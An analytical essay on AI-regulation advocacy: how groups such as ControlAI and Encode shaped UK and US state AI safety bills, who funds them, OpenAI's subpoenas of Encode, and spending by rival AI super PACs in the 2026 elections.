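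The assessment rates ControlAI's request as "high", meaning that politicians took a risk by signing. That rating seems too high. The statement calls for the UK to deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation", so a Labour MP who signed it would be asking a Labour government to keep its word. Friends of the Earth asked MPs only to sign a parliamentary motion, which the assessment calls a low-commitment action, but the motion called for a kind of law that no country had yet passed.

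ControlAI won over about half of the politicians it met. That figure sensibly leaves out those who signed before the meeting started. But politicians who accept a meeting about extinction are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore ControlAI's email, so ControlAI couldn't expect to win over half of the rest.

The assessment invited criticism, but its figures came from ControlAI's own impact report, website and staff, and ControlAI could comment on a draft. Outsiders can check the number of signatures, since the signatories are public, but not the number of meetings or the conversion rate. The claim least supported by the assessment's evidence is that giving ControlAI more money would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce extinction risk. The assessment's comparison table covers staff and signatures, but not money or any effect on AI development.

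### From signatures to a law

Of the campaigns in the table, the Big Ask led most directly to an act of Parliament. The government announced a climate change bill 18 months after the campaign began, and it became law in November 2008. By then 64 percent of MPs had signed the motion, and about 200,000 people had written to their representatives. By May 2026, about 7 percent of MPs supported ControlAI. Zero Hour had nearly twice as many supporters and was still campaigning for its bill.

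Most of ControlAI's supporters were also poorly placed to pass a law quickly, because ministers control most of the Commons' time. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza found records of only about one meeting between a minister and ControlAI, compared with at least 530 documented meetings between ministers and the AI industry and its allies. At the department responsible for AI, industry voices outnumbered others by almost nine to one. lgonza presents this as the opposition ControlAI faced, but rightly notes that meeting companies is part of a minister's job. lgonza also cautions that the figures aren't directly comparable, because the industry concentrates on ministers while ControlAI concentrates on briefing backbenchers and peers.

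Signatures led to some parliamentary action. ControlAI's supporters held two debates in the Lords and proposed the March 2026 amendment on emergency shutdowns. In September, more than 70 MPs and peers endorsed its much stricter bill, but the government rejected it. lgonza had acknowledged in May that "much remains to be seen" about whether parliamentary support would become policy.

ControlAI could learn more about its effect by inviting MPs to briefings in random order, since it can't brief them all at once. It could then compare the questions, speeches and votes of MPs invited early with those of MPs still waiting. That would show whether briefings change what MPs do in Parliament, which matters more than whether they sign its campaign statement.

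### Modest bills passed and stronger ones failed

The state laws offer a different kind of evidence, because legislatures tried several versions of similar ideas. *Toward a Federal Framework* is a 2026 report by Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It compared six state bills with the EU's code of practice, the voluntary commitments that 20 companies made at the Seoul summit, and a proposal by Anthropic. The strictest bills failed, while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice have become law".

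Bills also became more modest as they advanced. New York's RAISE Act lost its compulsory outside checks, as SB 53 did. It also lost its whistleblower protections and a ban on deploying models that were too dangerous. None of the later state bills revived SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely. The bills usually kept a duty to write and publish a safety framework and to assess and reduce risks, much as the leading companies had already promised to do.

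CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect". Once California had enacted a version the industry could accept, bills in New York and Massachusetts quickly moved towards it. If that is right, a group that influenced SB 53 also influenced laws in states where it had done little work. But the cuts made to California's bill also spread, even to New York, where Encode had supported a stricter text.

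The pattern rests on only six state bills, of which three became law, one was vetoed, and two hadn't passed. Illinois is an exception, since it kept its compulsory audits despite the industry's objections. The comparison also leaves out the bills in Nebraska, Utah and Tennessee, which failed even though most were no stricter than SB 53 on frontier AI. Modest requirements seem to have helped bills pass in California and New York, where governors insisted on them, but they didn't guarantee success. Some of the details are also out of date. CSIS gives Illinois's reporting deadline as 15 days, but the enacted law sets it at 72 hours.

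Drafting groups could conclude from these results that they should ask for less, because modest bills pass, or that they should keep asking for more than they expect to get, because a strict first draft may make the later compromise look reasonable. SB 1047 and SB 53 fit the second conclusion quite well, but one pair of bills isn't enough to show that the first caused the second to pass.

CSIS describes the laws as a product of "coevolution" between governments and companies, with the same few experts and civil society groups taking part in several places. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then helped lead work on the EU's code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford worked on both the code and the report by Newsom's experts. Similar clauses in Brussels and Sacramento may therefore come from the same people, rather than from one legislature copying another or from any group's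 draft.

Laws that resemble company promises could still make a difference, because companies haven't kept those promises very well. CSIS cites one project that graded companies on the Seoul commitments and gave the highest grade, a B-minus, to Anthropic. In another group's ratings of risk management, the top company scored 34 percent. The graders are safety advocates with high standards, but their results suggest that a law could improve on voluntary action.

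### Content, timing or agenda?

Drafting groups have most clearly influenced which subjects legislators take up. In California, two of SB 53's three sponsors had already backed SB 1047, and the argument over that bill led Newsom to appoint his experts. In Britain, probably no one outside these groups would have had a bill to ban superintelligence ready for Sobel in September 2026. But AI companies' products also put the subject on the agenda, and after the accidents of summer 2026 legislators had little need for a group to tell them that AI could be dangerous.

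SB 53 is the best case for outside drafters affecting when a law passes. When the experts' final report came out in June 2025, California's deadline for introducing new bills had passed. Wiener could add safety plans and incident reporting within weeks because SB 53, a bill on related issues sponsored by the three groups, was already halfway through the legislature. A new bill would normally have had to wait until January 2026, so amending SB 53 may have saved about a year. But Wiener might have found another bill to amend, or introduced SB 53 without any sponsors.

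That year could also have affected New York's law. Governor Hochul was deciding what to do about the RAISE Act in December 2025, and SB 53 gave her an enacted text to use in its place. Without SB 53, she might have vetoed New York's bill or signed a stronger version, closer to the original.

The evidence that outside drafters changed the content of laws is thinner and mostly concerns single clauses. The Secure AI Project was one of four sources of the Illinois amendments, and three congressional offices accepted the Center for AI Policy's edits, though only by the Center's own account. SB 53's sponsors backed the whistleblower protections from the start but may not have written them. Governors and industry usually prevailed on the bigger question of how strict the laws should be. The groups wanted audits in California and didn't get them. Illinois adopted audits, but no public record shows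 whose idea that was.

Wiener's office and the three sponsors could clear up some of this uncertainty. They presumably still have the drafts they exchanged in 2025. If they published them with dates, anyone could compare successive versions of SB 53 and see which clauses the sponsors had supplied.

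## Who pays for these groups, and whom do they answer to?

Information about who paid for the work of SB 53's sponsors is only partly public. American non-profits file yearly tax returns that anyone can read, but the public copies leave out donors' names. Researchers usually have to look for the gifts in the returns of private foundations, which must list their grants. Often they can trace the money only as far as a donor-advised fund, which appears as the giver even though a wealthy person recommended the gift.

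### Where the money comes from

Encode has said more about its funding than the Secure AI Project, its partner in Nebraska, Utah and Tennessee. In 2023 Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, told Politico that the group's money came mainly from the philanthropies of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. The Washington Examiner found in more recent tax filings that grantmakers linked to Omidyar and to major Democratic donors were still supporting Encode. The Examiner gave no amounts, so it is unclear whether Encode still depends mainly on Omidyar.

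The Secure AI Project doesn't name its donors. Its head, Nick Beckstead, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The project's policy director also worked there. A grant from Coefficient wouldn't be surprising, but their past jobs there aren't evidence of one.

Coefficient's importance to the wider field is clearer because it publishes many of its grants. Under its old name, it gave several million dollars to the Center for AI Safety, the research charity whose lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is another major donor to AI safety work and co-founded the Future of Life Institute. That institute's largest gift came from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. ControlAI is a British company, so it has to file accounts, but company law doesn't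 require it to name its donors.

Some of these donors have invested in the companies that the groups want to regulate. Tallinn and Moskovitz were both early investors in Anthropic. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, describes Coefficient as having close ties to many top AI executives, especially at Anthropic. A person with a stake in Anthropic could therefore fund the drafting of rules that Anthropic would have to follow.

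That's a conflict of interest, but the groups haven't behaved as if Anthropic controlled them. Three of them sponsored a version of SB 1047 that Anthropic wanted narrowed, and Encode's general counsel publicly attacked Anthropic's draft federal bill.

### Unelected authors and a few donors

One objection to Encode and ControlAI writing laws is that nobody elected them. The usual reply is that they only propose text, which elected politicians can rewrite or reject, as they did with SB 1047 and have so far done with ControlAI's bill.

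This answer works for formal power but is less convincing when legislators can't judge the text for themselves. An aide can read a definition of catastrophic risk in an afternoon, but won't easily learn which other definitions the group considered and why it rejected them. Opponents provide some of the missing scrutiny. The trade associations that fought SB 53 went through its clauses in detail and won changes. But they can only do this once a bill is public, and by then the group has already settled many of the questions to be debated.

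A second complaint is that a few donors set the agenda, which they can do without dictating any clause. If the main funders prefer transparency to licensing, groups that favour transparency will hire staff while groups that favour licensing struggle, and legislators will see more transparency bills. The Center for AI Policy's closure fits this complaint, because the funders who declined to support it didn't have to tell anyone why.

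The pool of donors has since widened. According to Curi, the Guardrails Alliance, an AI safety group backed by technology workers, has raised $11.7 million. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, started giving after seeing how much the industry's allies were raising. Donors told Curi that they cared less about particular policies than about industry money frightening candidates into silence. If so, they are unlikely to be dictating the wording of laws. But most of this money still comes from people in technology and finance, who aren't typical of the public the laws are meant to protect.

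### Do safety rules protect large companies?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry, or part of it, shapes regulation to benefit itself. Citation Needed's *Public First*, a profile on a site that tracks technology companies' political spending, notes that critics suspect Anthropic of pushing policies that would benefit the company.

If a safety law cost every covered developer $5 million a year in staff and paperwork, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01 percent of it on compliance. A company with $600 million would spend about 0.8 percent, a share more than 80 times as large. The larger company might therefore welcome the law despite the cost, particularly if it already does most of what the law requires, as Anthropic said it did in the case of SB 53.

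The groups can answer that their laws mostly spare small companies. SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, for example, would save a start-up nearly all of that $5 million. The company with $600 million in revenue would still have to pay it, and the capture argument is strongest for firms like this one that are big enough to be covered but much smaller than the leaders.

Some of the richest people in AI are also spending heavily against such laws, which they would be unlikely to do if the laws simply protected established companies. But the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who fund much of that opposition, have their own stakes in start-ups to protect. Both camps stand to gain from the rules they prefer, so accusing the other side of self-interest does little to show which rules are better.

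It is more useful to check a bill's clauses for signs that developers have captured it. Such clauses might let developers choose and pay their own evaluators, or block stricter state rules with weak federal ones. Encode, LawAI and others objected to one or both in Anthropic's draft.

### Partisan ties

Encode calls itself nonpartisan, but the Examiner found that several members of its small staff had worked for Democratic lawmakers or left-of-centre groups. Revanur had interned for Cori Bush, then a Democratic member of Congress. Encode also published a blog post criticising Immigration and Customs Enforcement, but later took it down. The Examiner quoted Mike Watson of the conservative Capital Research Center, who had written that nothing is inherently wrong with conservative groups taking liberal money, but that "skepticism is warranted" if they then start moving left.

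Encode's best reply is its record. It has promoted Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator, as well as Pete Buttigieg, a Democrat, and Republicans introduced the bills it backed in Nebraska, Utah and Tennessee. Apart from the added chapters on children, those bills had much the same content as laws passed by Democrats, so the groups weren't offering each party a different policy. A Republican legislator would still reasonably want to know who employed the advocates before. The removal of the blog post weakens Encode's case because it looks like an attempt to hide the tie.

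### Whom each of them answers to

| | Regulator | Drafting group | Company lobbyist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can dismiss the leaders? | Usually a president, governor or minister | The group's board | The company's executives |
| Who can cut the money? | Usually the legislature | Donors | The company |
| Who can overturn a decision? | Courts and the legislature | Nobody has to, because a draft binds no one | Nobody has to, for the same reason |
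| Who can see internal records? | Anyone, through records laws with many exceptions | Outsiders see only tax and lobbying reports, unless a court orders more | Much the same, plus financial reports if the company is listed |

Regulators answer to more people than these groups do because regulators can do more harm. Developers need to be able to go to court over an unlawful order that costs them money, but they can respond to a model bill they dislike by arguing against it.

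People know who pays OpenAI's lobbyists and roughly what the company wants. A drafting group says it acts for the public, but the public can't remove its leaders and often can't find out who funds it. Legislators can stop consulting a group that gives them bad text. This is a real sanction because the group depends on being trusted, but it only works for mistakes that legislators notice.

Companies also have some internal checks. Curi reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a planned second gift of $25 million to a political fund partly because OpenAI's staff revolted. A donor to a small non-profit rarely faces scrutiny from thousands of well-informed employees.

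Public records laws apply to drafting groups only indirectly, through the government offices they write to. A journalist could request, and might get, an email from Encode to California's Office of Emergency Services about incident reports, but probably couldn't get a draft clause that Encode sent to a legislator's aide. Congress exempted itself from the federal Freedom of Information Act, and California's separate records law for its legislature exempts members' correspondence.

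### OpenAI's subpoenas

A court can order much more disclosure than a records law can, and in 2025 OpenAI tried to use a court to get information from Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. That August, while SB 53 was before the Legislature, a sheriff's deputy served Calvin at his home with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, according to Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (2025). Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*, reports that OpenAI issued two subpoenas, one to Encode and one to Calvin personally.

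OpenAI was in a legal fight with Elon Musk, and Encode had criticised OpenAI's plans to restructure. Calvin said that OpenAI wanted his communications about SB 53 with California lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* quotes him as saying that OpenAI used the Musk lawsuit as a "pretext" to intimidate its critics and imply that Musk was behind them all. In a thread that thezvi reproduces in *OpenAI #15*, Calvin explained that he kept quiet until Newsom had signed the bill because he didn't want to distract from it.

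Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told critics that subpoenas are a standard way to gather information in litigation, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had "a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI". He also published an excerpt that he said contained every request for documents.

Kwon's question was fair. If Musk had secretly funded a campaign against OpenAI's restructuring, that could have mattered to the case, and legislators would have wanted to know. But OpenAI could have asked about Musk's money without asking for a lawyer's messages to legislators about a pending bill. Fortune, citing the San Francisco Standard, reports that OpenAI had offered little evidence that its rivals were funding the groups it targeted.

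*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* reports that, besides Encode, OpenAI targeted Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog called the Midas Project. Johnston avoided, at least for a time, handing over everything OpenAI had asked for. When he then tried to buy legal insurance, every insurer turned him down, and at least one said the reason was the dispute between OpenAI and Musk.

The judge had allowed OpenAI to seek evidence about Musk's attempt to acquire the company, but said in August that the court was reconsidering after seeing how much OpenAI was asking for. It isn't clear whether any of the groups had to hand it all over. The subpoenas didn't stop SB 53. But fighting a subpoena takes time and lawyers, and Encode had only three people, according to Fortune.

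The Decoder also writes that Encode "helped draft" SB 53. That is plausible, but the Legislature's records don't confirm it.

### The rival election funds

Most of the money in AI politics goes to elections. Super PACs are American political funds that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. They can make legislators more or less willing to introduce a bill, but they don't write bills themselves.

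Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. Andreessen and Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Public First started a few months later to oppose it and to support stronger safeguards. Its network gets most of its money from Anthropic, according to Citation Needed. Brad Carson leads the network's fund for Democrats and also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies on how Anthropic is regulated. His two roles don't show that Anthropic funds the lobbying group.

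Anthropic announced its first $20 million gift in February 2026, to Public First Action, a non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors. According to WYSU (2026), a public radio station, Anthropic said it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while others spent heavily against regulation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*.

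Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred Public First Action from spending the company's money on elections. This restriction matters less than it seems to, because if Anthropic's money pays for the non-profit's staff and issue advertising, the non-profit can spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

On the other side, Leading the Future has its own non-profit arm, Build American AI, which Citation Needed says doesn't have to disclose its donors either. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the network also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and that a watchdog alleges this broke federal disclosure rules.

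The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who introduced New York's RAISE Act and then ran for Congress. Public First spent almost twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him, but he lost the Democratic primary in June. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is little evidence that voters opposed regulation. Bores's loss might still worry a legislator who is considering an AI bill and can't count on $15 million of help.

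AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in all. The table gives some of the most competitive races, using Sataua's figures.

| Race | Leading the Future's network | Public First's network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | More than $8.1 million against Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | None reported | Graham lost |
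| Florida 25th | About $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | About $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Montana 1st | About $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | None reported | Flint conceded |
| Nebraska, Senate | None reported | About $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

Graham's opponent turned the industry's support against her by calling her "Data Center Darline", as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", though its own candidate had lost in Florida. In Sataua's tally of the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost. Democrats won both chambers that year, so these losses are weak evidence of what voters think of AI laws.

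The funds' own win rates are even less informative. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) explains how safe races inflated the win rate of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency fund whose methods the AI industry copied. Fairshake claimed to have backed the winner in about 92 percent of its races. It won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Giving money to safe candidates may still buy goodwill in Congress, but it doesn't show that the fund can decide an election. White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) found that the side backed by crypto and AI money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election.

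Leading the Future had just over $20 million left at the end of the campaign, so it can keep spending. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) finds that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterms, while Curi puts spending by AI safety groups and donors at $48 million. These totals don't measure opposing camps, because the larger one includes Anthropic's gifts, which went to the side that wants more regulation.

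### What a group could disclose

Campaign Legal Center wants stronger transparency rules for political spending. Drafting groups could go further without waiting for a law. The most useful disclosure would be a list of everyone who gives more than, say, 5 percent of the budget, with the amounts and the person behind any donor-advised fund. A group can't easily risk offending a donor who provides 80 percent of its money, but it could manage without one of ten equal donors.

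To judge a group's independence, outsiders would need to know its donors' names, whether the donors, board members and senior staff hold shares in AI companies, and what conditions came with the grants. They could then look for cases in which the group took a position that would cost its donors money. Encode's attack on Anthropic's draft is some evidence of independence, but it would be stronger if Encode published how much of its funding, if any, came from people with a stake in Anthropic.

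Groups have decent reasons to keep some donors secret. An engineer who gives $500 to a group that wants to regulate the engineer's employer may fear for their job, and after the subpoenas a larger donor might worry about legal action. In 2021 the US Supreme Court stopped California from demanding the names of charities' major donors, partly to protect people's freedom to associate. A 5 percent disclosure threshold would keep the engineer's name private. A full donor list from Encode would have answered Kwon's question about who was funding it, but not his question about whom it was working with.

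Legislators could ask for such a list themselves. California's utilities committee already requires a bill author's office to name the bill's source on a form before the hearing. The committee could add a question about the source's largest donors.
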